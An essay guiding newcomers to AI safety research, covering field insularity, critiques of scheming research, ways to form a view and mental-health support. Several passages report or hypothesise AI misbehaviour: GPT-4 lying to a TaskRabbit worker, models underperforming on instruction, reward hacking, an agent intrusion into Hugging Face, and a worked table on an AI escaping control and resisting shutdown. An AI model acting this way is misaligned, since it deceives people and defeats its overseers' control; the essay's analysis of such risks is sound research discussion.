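AI ethics researchers study harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and unaccountable decisions. They work on some of the same problems as AI safety researchers and would be an obvious group to offer them informed disagreement. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often the two groups work together. They gathered 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and labelled authors by whether their papers used the vocabulary of safety, of ethics or of both. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. If authors had collaborated regardless of label, the figure would have been about 51%.

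The two groups are clearly separate, but less so than the headline figure of 83.1% suggests. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety authors' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics authors' collaborations were with their own side. The three percentages are almost exactly consistent if the 83.1% leaves out everyone who used both vocabularies, who made up 51% of the authors in the network.

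Roytburg and Miller also warn that the link between AI safety and AI ethics depends on a handful of people. The best-connected 1% of authors sit on 58% of the shortest co-author chains between the two fields. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was still 53%, so most of this dependence is probably normal in science. They have better evidence that the fields are far apart, since they could connect only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs within five steps of co-authorship, compared with the 21.5% they expected by chance.

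Roytburg and Miller also define safety very broadly. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) rechecked most of the same papers using a narrower definition centred on misalignment, misuse and loss of control. Only 27% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had counted as safety still qualified. Most of the others were about general reliability or ordinary machine learning. People who worry about existential risk could therefore be more or less isolated than the 83.1% figure implies. Roytburg and Miller also excluded online preprints, which many safety researchers use instead of conferences, and anyone with only one paper, which leaves out most newcomers.

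Silva criticises the field for treating racism as a lesser problem than catastrophe, and provides some evidence of how much safety and ethics papers differ. Using language models to classify abstracts, Silva found that 11% of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. A safety paper on the inside of a neural network may have no reason to mention such harm. Still, a newcomer who reads only her colleagues' work will rarely come across the argument that they have chosen the wrong problems.

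### What happened to the talking apes

A close community may also judge its own evidence too leniently. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) made this argument about research on "scheming", where an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute and take the danger seriously, but they compared the research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

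A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Researchers who had raised apes almost as their own children collected such examples and were confident that the animals could use language. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped to prove this with his own chimp, Nim. He recorded every session and counted the signs, then discovered that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim. After he published this result, the funding disappeared.

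Summerfield and colleagues saw the same weaknesses in work on scheming, including striking anecdotes and missing comparisons. In one well-known story, GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and lied to him about being blind, but a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and done the browsing for the model. In another study, models gave wrong answers to dangerous questions after researchers told them to, which might show only that models follow instructions. Most papers on scheming came from a small set of overlapping authors in "a tight-knit community" that already expected very powerful AI soon, so Summerfield and colleagues saw a constant risk of groupthink.

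Summerfield and colleagues didn't show that closeness between researchers caused the weak methods. Terrace, the Gardners (who raised Washoe) and the other ape researchers ran separate projects, and wanting a particular answer was apparently enough to mislead them. Terrace, who corrected the mistake, had been an enthusiast himself, but he had a complete record and was willing to publish a disappointing result. Researchers on scheming already share much of their data and code, as Summerfield and colleagues acknowledge, so they are better placed to catch errors than the ape researchers were.

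The paper is from July 2025, and part of it is out of date, because a year later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the real world rather than in an invented office scenario. The incident doesn't establish what the agents were "trying" to do, so the advice about careful language still applies. Eric Drexler, known for his early work on nanotechnology, complains that the field assumes any sufficiently capable AI will resemble an animal with its own drives, and that this assumption "approaches dogma". A newcomer can easily absorb it from how her colleagues talk, without ever hearing anyone argue for it.

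### Fifty-nine leaders at a summit

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, surveyed attendees. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, the mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The median respondent gave even odds of artificial general intelligence (AI able to do more than 90% of today's jobs better and more cheaply than people) by 2033. Respondents agreed most clearly about priorities, with 43 of the 59 wanting more effort on the danger that a person or group will use AI to seize lasting power.

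A critic on the EA Forum called this an echo chamber. He said the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a certain cluster of ideas, had them read memos by some of the most central people in that cluster, polled them, and then announced that the field's leaders agreed. The memos had promoted work on exactly this kind of human takeover. He guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. Another commenter asked whether the organisers had invited the sharpest critics of the consensus, such as the leading advocates of a pause in AI development.

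An organiser accepted that the event selected for certain views but thought the reading had less effect than the critic implied. The organisers highlighted some memos at first but soon switched to ranking memos by attendees' votes. Many people had probably answered before reading the memos, though the organiser didn't have full data on this.

The objection is strongest for the question about priorities, where the result matches the memos. Comparing answers given before reading the memos with answers given after would settle it. The objection is weaker for the risk estimates, which range from 5% to 95%, because people repeating one another wouldn't differ that much. Still, people who think the risk is tiny rarely enter the field, so a newcomer can learn from the median of 25% what the field's leaders believe, but it isn't a neutral expert estimate.

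The forecasts of when AI will arrive were much closer together, with half falling between 2031 and 2036. Among the AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues in 2023, the middle half of the dates for full automation ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. The definitions differ and a lot happened between the two sets of forecasts, but those from the summit probably understate how much informed people disagree.

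### What close groups are good for

Tight groups also have advantages over looser ones. Alex Altair, who was recruiting for a small research team, told Transformer that it was "so much easier" to take on someone he already knew, because he had to vet everybody else. Colleagues who share assumptions can work on a technical question without first defending the whole subject. They can also develop an unusual idea together until it is good enough to withstand criticism. Having one another to talk to helped several people at the research group Epoch AI develop views that most of the field rejected, including long timelines and optimism about controlling AI. Some critics thought these views were plainly wrong, but Zollman's models give some reason to want several such groups rather than one.

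When people rely on those they know, strangers can't tell whether the trust is deserved. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a formal code under which researchers would publish their materials and document their claims well enough for outsiders to challenge them. This would make research groups' work easier to check without making the groups less close.

MATS worries that if nobody learns from experts, the field will fill up with confident beginners repeating old mistakes. It also worries that if everyone simply adopts a mentor's picture of the problem, nobody will question the existing approaches. One commenter thought MATS was too nervous about this second danger. He argued that beginners who learn mainly from other beginners have the most naive views, and that the field needs more experts who are willing to teach.

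In a 2023 statement, MATS described how it addresses both. It rarely takes anyone without a mentor, and tells fellows to "download but don't defer", meaning they should learn to reproduce a mentor's reasoning but needn't accept it. Fellows' research plans must set out a threat model and explain how the project would help. Fellows with the same mentor usually share an office, but MATS tries to split them up for housing and discussion groups. Its seminar speakers disagree with one another, and several fellows have changed mentors. Fellows can get advice from separate staff, so they don't have to raise doubts with the person who will evaluate them.

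These are sensible measures, and mixing the housing is particularly easy, but there is no published evidence that they make fellows think more independently. A fellow can copy her mentor's threat model into the research plan, and fellows don't always want the debate. MATS has repeatedly tried workshops and reading groups on the field's big strategic questions, but they attracted much less interest than the seminars. A programme could run a simple test by asking fellows on the first and last days what they believe, why, and what would change their minds. It would have a problem if they all moved towards their own mentors' conclusions but couldn't give better reasons than before.

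### Living among colleagues

A participant in the Generator Residency, held at the shared office Constellation in the summer of 2026, described how AI safety can fill a person's whole life in the Bay Area. People discuss it over lunch, go home to housemates who work on it and meet the same people at parties. One colleague was unsettled to find he had picked up the gestures and speaking rhythm of those around him, to the point that somebody could tell who had influenced him. The participant was mostly glad of the experience, but noticed that it had changed which career choices seemed reasonable.

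Another resident arrived well connected and fairly sure of making a major life change to work in the field, but burned out quickly and moved back towards a conventional career. Workload didn't seem to be the only cause, since the resident already struggled to separate work from private life and now couldn't go anywhere without the subject coming up. One residency isn't enough to tell how common this is, and the participant suspected that other intense professions might be much the same.

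Much more serious accounts appeared in October 2021. Zoe Curzi described her time at Leverage Research, an organisation on the edge of the rationalist community that studied psychology and hoped to transform the world. She wrote that colleagues used experimental psychological techniques on one another and that she took a long time to recover after leaving. Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then wrote that much of what had gone wrong at Leverage had also happened around the institute. Taylor, who had a psychotic episode in 2017, described secrecy between colleagues and a fear that discussing AI timelines openly could bring disaster closer.

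Readers argued about the causes. Some who knew the institute didn't recognise Taylor's description and thought the comparison with Leverage unfair. Others put more weight on psychedelic drugs and on a separate circle of friends. She didn't think the main question was whether either organisation was a cult. Psychosis usually has several causes, including a person's own vulnerability, and nobody can tell from public posts how much each contributed. Two accounts can't show how often such things happen, and neither describes anything like a twelve-week fellowship with a research manager. They do show how exposed a person is when her employer, her friends and her beliefs about the survival of humanity all come from the same small group. If she starts to become ill, the people best placed to notice may share the ideas that frighten her, and leaving the job may mean losing her friends as well.

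Friends and relatives outside the field offer some protection. They knew the newcomer before she joined and may notice changes that her colleagues can't. They also make her explain herself in ordinary words, which quickly reveals the steps in her reasoning that she has taken on trust. They won't always be right, and it helps to ask exactly what they object to. A mother may accept that AI is dangerous and still think her son is mad to drop out of university. A former colleague may respect the cause but find its organisations amateurish.

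The Generator participant planned to study these relationships in autumn 2026 by interviewing about twenty people through SPAR, including, where possible, relatives and old friends of those who had entered the field. The participant expected to worry less if the first ten interviews suggested that people's relationships were mostly fine. Until there are results, a newcomer moving to Berkeley can protect herself with fairly little effort by living with at least one person who works on something else, calling an old friend every week, and choosing a doctor or therapist with no connection to her employer.

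## Practical ways to form a view

A newcomer who keeps her old friends and lives away from her colleagues still has to work out what she thinks about AI. People in the field often tell her to think for herself, but that advice can do harm. The pressure to settle everything before joining almost kept Nanda out of the field.

Nanda had a safe alternative in quantitative finance, which he already knew he would enjoy. After graduating, he realised he could try AI safety for a year or two and still go back. He did three internships in a row and asked the researchers he met how their work would help. One of them, at OpenAI, said he himself had started without clear views and formed them gradually on the job. Nanda then joined Anthropic without being sure it was his best option, and he thinks he could have left within a few months if it had gone badly.

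A Finnish data scientist wrote in 2022 about trying and failing to form a view on the danger from AI. She had a master's degree in computer science, worked in AI and belonged to an effective altruism group where people worried about that danger. At first she said she didn't know enough to have an opinion. Then she decided she wasn't talented enough to work on the problem anyway. In 2021 she read two standard books, *Superintelligence* and *Human Compatible*, and later took an introductory course. Afterwards she could explain why some common reassurances about AI were wrong, but she still had no settled opinion on how much the danger mattered.

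She concluded that much of the obstacle to forming a view was social and emotional. If the danger was real, most of her teachers and colleagues were wrong about their own subject. If it wasn't, the movement she loved had made an enormous mistake, and she might have to leave it. In discussions she acted more confident than she was and used the jargon, so her doubts rarely came up and nobody could answer them. An acquaintance had even become less worried about AI because she, the expert, wasn't convinced. She finally asked her friends whether they would still want her around if she gave up on the question, and they said yes. People who have read for months and still can't say what they think might ask themselves which answer they are afraid of.

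### Taking a claim apart

Nanda describes forming a view as zooming in. A person starts with a large claim, splits it into smaller ones that would together make it true, and keeps splitting those until she reaches something she believes only because other people do. She can stop there and note whom she is trusting. Nobody finishes this process, because a question such as when human-level AI will arrive involves economics, computer hardware and politics as well as machine learning.

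Suppose a fellow starts with "AI could escape human control". Almost anything *could* happen, so she replaces this with a claim specific enough to be wrong, which is that before 2035 an AI system will keep acting against its developer's wishes and nobody will be able to stop it. She splits the claim into three parts: the AI is able to escape, it has a reason to, and people fail to stop it. She then splits each part in two and gives each half a row in a table, where she records how well she understands it and how likely she thinks it is if every row above it is true. The last column shows how her estimate for the whole claim changes when she moves only that row's probability from the bottom of her range to the top.

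| Part of the claim | Her mark | Her estimate (range) | Whole claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability: AI can break into well-defended systems unaided | Deferred | 95% (90–99%) | 4.3–4.8% |
| Ability: it can keep running on computers its developer doesn't control | Deferred | 60% (40–80%) | 3.0–6.1% |
| Reason: training gives it a goal its developer didn't intend | Understood | 80% (70–90%) | 4.0–5.1% |
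| Reason: it resists correction in order to pursue that goal | Unclear | 40% (10–80%) | 1.1–9.1% |
| Failure: its developer doesn't notice in time | Deferred | 50% (30–70%) | 2.7–6.4% |
| Failure: nobody can shut it down afterwards | Unclear | 50% (30–70%) | 2.7–6.4% |

All the numbers are invented. Multiplying her six main estimates gives about 4.6%.

She marks the third row as understood because she once trained a small model that got high scores by exploiting a bug in the scoring, and can explain to a friend how that happened. She has never attacked a computer network, so for the first row she relies on people who have tested AI systems on one. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Both models got through it with their safeguards against misuse switched off. OpenAI's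 *Safety overview* (2026) had already stated that GPT-6 Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It makes sense for her to defer to the testers here because they could see whether the attack worked. She would also gain little by checking for herself, since her answer hardly changes across the whole range in that row.

The fourth row changes it most. She can recite the argument that power helps with nearly any goal, but she can't explain why a model trained to finish short tasks would have goals that extend beyond the task. So she investigates that row. She might read Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, then Eric Drexler's case against assuming that a capable AI has drives like an animal's, and split the row again.

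Rohin Shah has considered a demanding test of whether someone understands this part of the argument. She must describe an experiment that would show an AI system seeking power as a means to some other goal, in enough detail that a programmer could build it today. She might propose training a simple agent to collect coins in a simulated room where a switch sometimes turns it off. If the agent learns to block the switch, she has to rule out that training rewarded the blocking directly, perhaps by testing the agent in new rooms with a different kind of switch. Designing the experiment will show her what she had left vague, even if she never runs it.

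The 4.6% is the least useful part of the exercise. Multiplying the probabilities makes any long list look unlikely, since three parts at 80% give 51% and six give 26%. People also often forget to raise their estimates for the later parts to account for the earlier ones being true. The table covers only one route to disaster, leaving out, for example, companies willingly handing over control to AI because it makes them money.

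Another limit, according to Shah, is that beginners usually split the problem badly at first, and even experienced researchers split it differently from one another. He thinks the method works better for extending a partly formed view and for measuring how detailed it is. A fellow can therefore expect to redraw her table after a month of reading, and she will probably learn something from the rows she has to replace.

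### Learning how another person thinks

Each of her deferred rows depends on somebody's reasoning, and she can often ask that person about it. Nanda's main method is to ask a researcher why, concretely, their work would reduce the risk, then paraphrase the answer and ask what he got wrong. A fellow might tell an interpretability researcher, "So you want to read a model's internal workings in order to catch it lying before release." The researcher might answer that this is too ambitious and that the main aim is to check whether other safety tests can be trusted. This half-minute exchange reveals a misunderstanding that the fellow could otherwise have held for a year.

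Summarising an expert's view back to them works because experts find it easier to correct a wrong summary than to teach from nothing, and because people usually notice when they try to summarise something they haven't understood. People who can't do this on the spot can send a written summary afterwards. Nanda also asks researchers what would make them change direction. One may think their topic is the most important in the field, while another may have chosen theirs because they are good at it and enjoy it. A newcomer should draw very different conclusions from these two answers.

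When the data scientist disagreed with friends, they often sent her a link, which rarely addressed her particular confusion. If she had already read the piece, they tended to give up. She eventually asked what they had read before they were convinced, and they usually said they had always found the danger plausible, so the links had not convinced them. She wanted someone who would explain their own beliefs without relying on expert opinion, and who would put up with her messy doubts.

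Nanda recommends understanding an argument before evaluating it. People who do both at once tend to accept whatever sounds familiar and dismiss whatever sounds strange. To understand the argument, a person grants its assumptions and looks for its strongest form. If a step seems dubious, they write "assume this is true" beside it and continue. They then set a timer for five minutes, list as many objections as they can, and cross out the weak ones.

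Shah doubted that anyone could understand a view and still be unable to judge it. Nanda gave the example of short timelines. He could see that they follow if AI keeps improving predictably with more computing power, but he didn't know why people were confident that it would. Shah replied that this was the part Nanda hadn't understood. They agree that the next step is to note the gap in understanding and account for the uncertainty in any decision that depends on it.

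Predicting a senior researcher's answers is a stricter test than paraphrasing, because nobody is there to help. The writer who had talked to about 75 fellows suggests choosing someone who has published a lot, such as Carlsmith or Paul Christiano, and reading their work closely for about five hours a week while keeping a list of open questions. The fellow can then find an interview she hasn't read, cover the answers, and write down what she expects the researcher to say and why. If she predicts the conclusions but not the reasons, she has learned the researcher's opinions but not the reasoning behind them.

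A fellow who studies one researcher's views closely could end up able to think only like that researcher. One commenter on Nanda's advice argued that people who want new ideas should understand a problem reasonably well, then work on it themselves before looking at anyone's answer. A fellow can still learn from her chosen researcher this way if she attempts each question before reading what the researcher wrote about it.

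### Writing before one is ready

The shortest exercise takes an hour. Nanda suggests opening a blank document, setting a timer and writing out the case for AI safety being the most important problem to work on. When people run out of things to write, they reread the text, question whatever seems confusing or dubious, and then add counterarguments. It is best not to look anything up, because the places where people get stuck show them which steps they have been taking on trust.

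Many people are surprised by how soon they get stuck when explaining something they thought they understood. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then explain step by step how they worked. People lowered their ratings after trying. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation of one's own understanding the illusion of explanatory depth. It probably affects beliefs about AI at least as much, since a fellow in an AI safety programme hears phrases such as "power-seeking" every day without having to explain them. She should therefore write down, step by step, how a catastrophe would happen, as well as her reasons for believing one is likely.

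There is also evidence that explaining helps people learn. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) summarises research in which students who explained ideas to themselves while studying did better on tests, because they noticed gaps in their understanding and connected new concepts. Those students had textbooks and questions with known answers. Nobody seems to have tested whether explaining gives people more accurate beliefs about AI risk, which would be hard to test because no one can check the answers. Explaining a view is more likely to make it clearer than to make it correct.

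Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes a longer method based on this kind of writing in *Learning By Writing* (2022). He reads one to three of the most prominent pieces on each side of a question and then, long before he feels qualified, writes down a bold answer and defends it. He lists the weaknesses in his own case, picks the one most likely to change his mind, and reads only about that. Then he rewrites the answer, often arguing the opposite to see how it feels. He repeats this until he can't easily find flaws in the draft, and asks other people to try.

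In one case he began with the claim that human life had steadily improved throughout history. After a little reading he wrote the reverse, that hunter-gatherers had got important things right and farming had ruined them. He now thinks both were wrong. He used the early draft to decide what to read next, whereas someone who tries to master both sides of every smaller dispute first could go on reading forever. After reading, he constantly feels he knows what he thinks, then starts writing and finds he doesn't. He calls the process exhausting, and says he ends up agreeing with the experts about half the time anyway. Working with others may make it easier. *Join a Learning By Writing group* proposes that a few people each pick a question and meet for an hour a week over four weeks to criticise one another's drafts.

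In *Minimal-trust investigations* (2021), Karnofsky describes a far more laborious method, in which he occasionally stops trusting other people on one narrow question and studies it until he can keep up with the experts. At GiveWell he helped investigate whether insecticide-treated bed nets prevent malaria. He read the main review of the evidence and many of the original trials. In some of them, researchers had visited homes daily or weekly to check that people used the nets, which charities don't do. The last trial had ended in 2001, so mosquitoes might since have become resistant to the insecticide. His team went to watch nets being handed out and looked for recent figures on their use. Some of the data on falling malaria turned out to be estimates that already assumed the nets worked.

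Karnofsky still believed roughly what he had believed at the start, with more doubts. The main benefit was learning whom to trust. He studies a small part of a subject thoroughly, sees who reasons carefully about it, and then gives those people's views more weight on the rest. The fellow with the table could do the same with her fourth row. Once she knows the argument about resisting correction well, she can tell which researchers deal with the strongest objections, and she has a better reason than fame to believe them about the rows she will never study.

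Karnofsky can rarely do such an investigation, and estimates that 99% of what he believes rests on some form of trust. One reader worried that people would use the grand name for a quick look at an article's citations, and suggested that they state how many hours they spent. Karnofsky also does smaller checks. When one person criticises another for saying something, he sometimes looks up the original, and he is surprised by how often the critic has misrepresented it. He would also like to repeat a key AI experiment and see what changes when he alters it. A technical fellow could do that with a small published result in a week or two.

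### Using an AI assistant

Many newcomers will ask a chatbot these questions first. Several recent experiments tested how that affects people's thinking, though none concerned AI risk.

In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people a set of documents of varying reliability and asked them to write an essay defending a decision on a civic problem. Some had a chatbot for the first third of the time, some throughout, some only for the last third, and some not at all. With 30 minutes, people who began on their own wrote better essays than those who had the chatbot from the start, and they remembered more of the documents. With 10 minutes, those who had the chatbot from the start wrote the better essays. People's ratings of their own critical thinking hardly differed between the groups, so they probably couldn't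 tell whether the chatbot had helped.

Eleftheriou and colleagues found a similar gap between confidence and learning when they compared four versions of an AI assistant. People who used an ordinary chatbot learned the least, yet felt they had understood a lot. Those who used a version that gave hints learned the most. The 85 participants were split across the four versions, so each group was small and the comparison is rough.

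The largest study is *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026). In its first experiment, people worked through 12 fraction problems with or without a chatbot that knew the answers, and then everyone did three more alone. Those who had used the chatbot solved 57% of the last three, compared with 74% for the others, and skipped nearly twice as many. But the method of excluding weak participants probably exaggerated the gap. A second experiment corrected this. Among the 585 people analysed, those who had used the chatbot solved 71%, compared with 77% for the others, and the difference in skipping was too small to be reliable.

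How people used the chatbot seemed to matter more. In the second experiment, those who mostly asked it for answers solved 65% of the problems when later working alone. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had a chatbot. Liu and colleagues didn't assign people to ask for hints or answers, so the more motivated may have chosen hints. People who had the chatbot and ignored it did best, at 89%, which can't be an effect of using it.

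Together these studies support an order of work in which a fellow writes her own case first, however bad, and then asks the model to find the weakest step or argue the other side. If she starts by asking it for a threat model, she will get a fluent one, and may mistake being able to follow it for being able to produce it. She can check by explaining the argument to someone else without looking at it. Asking the model first may serve her better the night before a deadline, but she will probably remember less.

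She may also want a model's opinion on which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models' judgement on 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model, Fable 5, chose the same proposal as experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten points either way. Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the paper thought that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

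Before discussing the proposals, the human researchers agreed with one another only about 53% of the time. Discussing them and leaving out judgements that people weren't confident about raised agreement to 68%. It rose to 77% when Baig and colleagues also kept only the pairs with a clear gap in scores. One expert's quick preference between two reasonable projects is therefore weak evidence, and a newcomer will learn more from hearing two experts argue about them.

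Models do much better once somebody has chosen the problem and a way to score it. *TasteVal* (2026), a test by P-Zero Research, measures how efficiently a model designs and interprets experiments on eight AI research tasks. The best model, Opus 5.5, reached the same score as the best human expert with less than half the computing power and at about a thirtieth of the cost. A fellow can reasonably let an AI plan her experiments, but the evidence gives her little reason to trust it over her mentor when deciding what the experiments should be about.

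### Thinking first or working first

Nanda and Shah disagree about when to do this thinking. Nanda advises people not to isolate themselves to do it. He thinks views develop while a person does research, hears criticism and talks to colleagues, and he suggests that a newcomer spend ten hours pursuing an idea and write up whatever happens. Shah says he formed his views by more or less shutting himself in his room for months and thinking about safety. He read a great deal and talked to other junior graduate students, but his research at the time was mostly irrelevant to his views. Nanda replied that he would find such isolation hard and exhausting, and that his own advice might not suit everyone.

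Shah points out that someone who works on learning from human feedback will naturally develop opinions about it. She won't learn from her experiments whether AI is likely to escape control, because nobody can run the experiment that would settle that question. A newcomer therefore has to set aside time for the larger question, especially during a fellowship, when deadlines leave little time to spare.

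Nanda suggests spending about 10% of working time on such thinking in the long run, and more before a major career decision. In a twelve-week fellowship, 10% is six working days. That is enough for the blank page, a table like the one above, several conversations with paraphrasing, and a few rounds of Karnofsky's writing method on one row of the table, but not for a minimal-trust investigation.

How detailed a view a newcomer needs depends on her job. Someone who wants to lead her own research needs a detailed view of her area and of how it might reduce the danger from AI. Shah couldn't immediately think of anyone who did great independent safety research without one. Forming such a view can take years, and Nanda compares it to a PhD, which gives a person an expert's view of one small topic. A fellow with a good mentor can start with much less and build her view on the job. Engineers, research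 assistants and operations staff usually need only the main arguments and someone to trust. People who run student groups mostly need to help others think, which means presenting several researchers' views fairly and admitting which points they are taking on trust.

Almost everyone has to act before their view is settled. After more than a year of full-time safety research, Nanda was still very confused about the big questions. Waiting also takes time away from useful work. Suppose a fellow has a year and two possible projects. The better one would produce three units of useful work a month and the other two, and she is 60% sure which is better. If she starts the one she favours at once, she can expect 31.2 units. A month of thinking leaves her eleven months, so it is worthwhile only if it makes her more than about 84% sure. A week is worthwhile if it makes her more than about 65% sure. A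 few days of hard thought are often worth it, but months rarely are unless the stakes are much higher than this.

The calculation assumes that the worse project is merely less useful and that she can't switch. If she can change projects after two months, as Nanda could have left Anthropic, she has even less reason to wait. She has more reason to wait if one of the options might do harm or is hard to undo, such as dropping out of a degree or taking a job that speeds up dangerous AI. When she goes ahead, she can write down what she is assuming, whom she is trusting and a date to review the decision, so that she doesn't have to reopen the question every evening.

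## What support exists and whether it works

A fellow who still reopens the question every evening may need help from someone else. Therapists diagnose and treat disorders. Coaches work on habits, decisions and motivation, but anyone can call themselves a coach, so she has to ask about their training. The EA Mental Health Navigator, a directory for effective altruists, lists about 80 providers. The blog Astral Codex Ten also lists psychiatrists and therapists whom its readers recommend.

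Some support is free. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's main conferences, has a community health team that people can contact about conflicts or bad experiences. Some people also form small groups that meet regularly to support one another. A commenter on the August 2026 EA Forum post about distress, who works in a different safety-critical industry, described meetings where people responsible for the same kind of hazard at different companies compared what they were seeing. The meetings were for solving technical problems, but because of them the commenter no longer felt alone with those problems.

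Fellowships often provide support on site. MATS has a community team, separate from the research managers, that looks after fellows' wellbeing and organises events. Its members' biographies mention public health, project management and community work, but not psychotherapy, so the team can listen to fellows and refer them but not treat them. Research managers give more practical help. MATS says the median fellow in winter 2023–24 reported gaining ten productive hours from having one. A fellow from early 2026 thought of them as life coaches who specialise in research. MATS does not appear to have measured whether either team reduces distress. Fellows may also be reluctant to tell staff they are struggling while the programme is deciding whether to extend their funding.

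### Free slots and unmet need

One coach has worked with effective altruists for nearly five years. Only about a dozen people have got in touch in that time, not counting those met at conferences, and fewer than half of the dozen became clients. Yet in *2021 EA Mental Health Survey Results*, 45% of respondents disagreed that they were receiving the care they needed. The survey was aimed at people who were already struggling, which makes the low number of enquiries more surprising.

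The same thing may happen outside the movement. NCPS, a British association of therapists, argues that the country underuses counsellors and psychotherapists while patients wait a long time for help, though it has an obvious interest in saying so.

Many people don't know what support exists. In the 2021 survey, 73% had never heard of the Mental Health Navigator. The operations lead at the non-profit Rethink Wellbeing says the group advertises mostly on forums, on Slack and through organisations it already knows, so many people in AI safety never see the notices. But one person who did know about the directories wrote in the August post that they hadn't found them very helpful when looking for a therapist.

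Cost probably matters more. An hour of coaching or therapy typically costs $100 to $200, according to Rethink Wellbeing. *2023 EA Mental Health and Productivity Survey Results* reports that 90% of respondents said they would be less likely to use anything that cost more than $100 a month. One session could use up that budget, so a coach can have free hours while a fellow who needs coaching can't afford it. In 2021, 28% of respondents sometimes or regularly had money problems because of their care, and 55% never did, though some of that 55% may never have paid for therapy.

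Stigma held back 59% of the 2021 respondents at least somewhat, but only 17% said it did so moderately or more. People willing to answer a survey about their own mental health probably feel less stigma than those who ignored it. Shame also keeps people in other groups from getting treatment. *App-Based Self-Help Program for Social Anxiety Disorder* (2026) cites research finding that fewer than 20% of people with the disorder received adequate treatment, partly because of shame, uncertainty about where to go and long waits.

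Poor fit with a therapist seems to be a problem for a minority, though people often mention it. Six respondents in 2021 wrote that they struggled to find a therapist they could trust or who accepted their values, and some had met therapists who saw wanting to do as much good as possible as pathological. In 2023, 93% of respondents didn't need their therapist to know anything about effective altruism. A good local therapist is enough for most problems, provided they don't treat a client's concern about AI as the illness.

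Respondents also wrote that they found it hardest to look for care when they felt worst. Someone with little energy has to compare dozens of profiles, check who can legally treat her where she lives, and write to several therapists who may be full. An employer could help by keeping a short list of therapists with openings and paying for the first few sessions. That would reduce the problems of reach, cost and effort, though nobody seems to have tested it in AI safety.

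### Inside the CBT Lab

The best-documented programme is the CBT Lab, which Rethink Wellbeing has run since 2023. Participants meet online in groups of five or six for 90 minutes a week over eight weeks. A volunteer leads each group, and a clinical psychologist trains and supervises the volunteers. Between meetings, participants read a workbook and practise techniques for problems such as perfectionism, procrastination and anxiety about their impact. They meet once more in week 12.

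The winter 2026–27 programme is free. Participants pay a deposit of $200, or less than $50 if they are in financial hardship, and get it back if they attend eight of the nine sessions and complete the surveys. The time may deter people more than the deposit does. The programme takes four to five hours a week, and 85% of respondents in 2023 said they would be less likely to use anything that took more than four hours a week.

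People who took part in The CBT Lab in 2025 reported 16% higher wellbeing, 20 to 30% fewer symptoms of depression and anxiety, and about eight extra productive hours a week. *Effectiveness of “The CBT Lab”, a Guided Group-Based Self-Help Program* (Kuhlmeier, Bernecker and colleagues, 2026) gives fuller results for 218 people over three years.

| Year | Depression score, week 0 | Week 12 | Fall | Fall in anxiety score | Sessions attended |
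|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 8.72 | 6.78 | 22% | 1.81 points | 83% |
| 2024 | 9.90 | 7.31 | 26% | 1.17 points | 81% |
| 2025 | 8.58 | 6.22 | 28% | 2.05 points | 90% |

The depression score runs from 0 to 24, and clinicians usually treat 10 or more as a sign of probable depression. The average participant began with mild symptoms, close to that threshold. Anxiety fell clearly in 2025, but the falls in the other two years could have been chance.

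No cohort had an untreated control group. After the 2023 pilot, Rethink Wellbeing acknowledged that the 42 participants might have improved for other reasons, such as the passage of time, and planned a randomised trial for 2024. It instead ran a comparison in which people chose between the standard programme, a version with less guidance, and one that taught Internal Family Systems, a therapy in which people get to know different "parts" of themselves. In its latest call for applicants, Rethink Wellbeing calls this a "controlled clinical trial" but also states that nobody was randomised and that there was no untreated group.

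People given less guidance attended only 51% of their sessions, yet Kuhlmeier and colleagues found no reliable difference in how much the groups improved. A lighter programme may work as well, or much of the improvement might have happened without any programme. The study was too small to settle this and, judging by its statistics, the depression analysis covered only about 95 of the 137 people in the three groups.

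Few people left the standard programme. Rethink Wellbeing's *How the CBT Lab Amplifies Effective Altruists’ Impact* reports that in 2024, 59 people started, 8 dropped out and 3 didn't complete the week 12 survey. The published gains come from the other 48, and people who found the programme useless were probably more likely to leave. Participants also reported every outcome themselves, and may have answered generously after twelve weeks of effort alongside a friendly volunteer.

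The "eight extra hours" a week include only 2.7 hours of extra work reported by participants in 2024. Rethink Wellbeing calculated the other 5.2 from participants' own judgement that they had become about 19% more productive. If the 11 people missing from the results gained nothing, the total falls from 7.9 hours to 6.4, of which 2.2 are hours actually worked. Rethink Wellbeing values the gain at $8,900 to $12,100 a year, roughly 20 times the programme's cost, but this assumes that the gain lasts a full year, and the published results stop at week 12.

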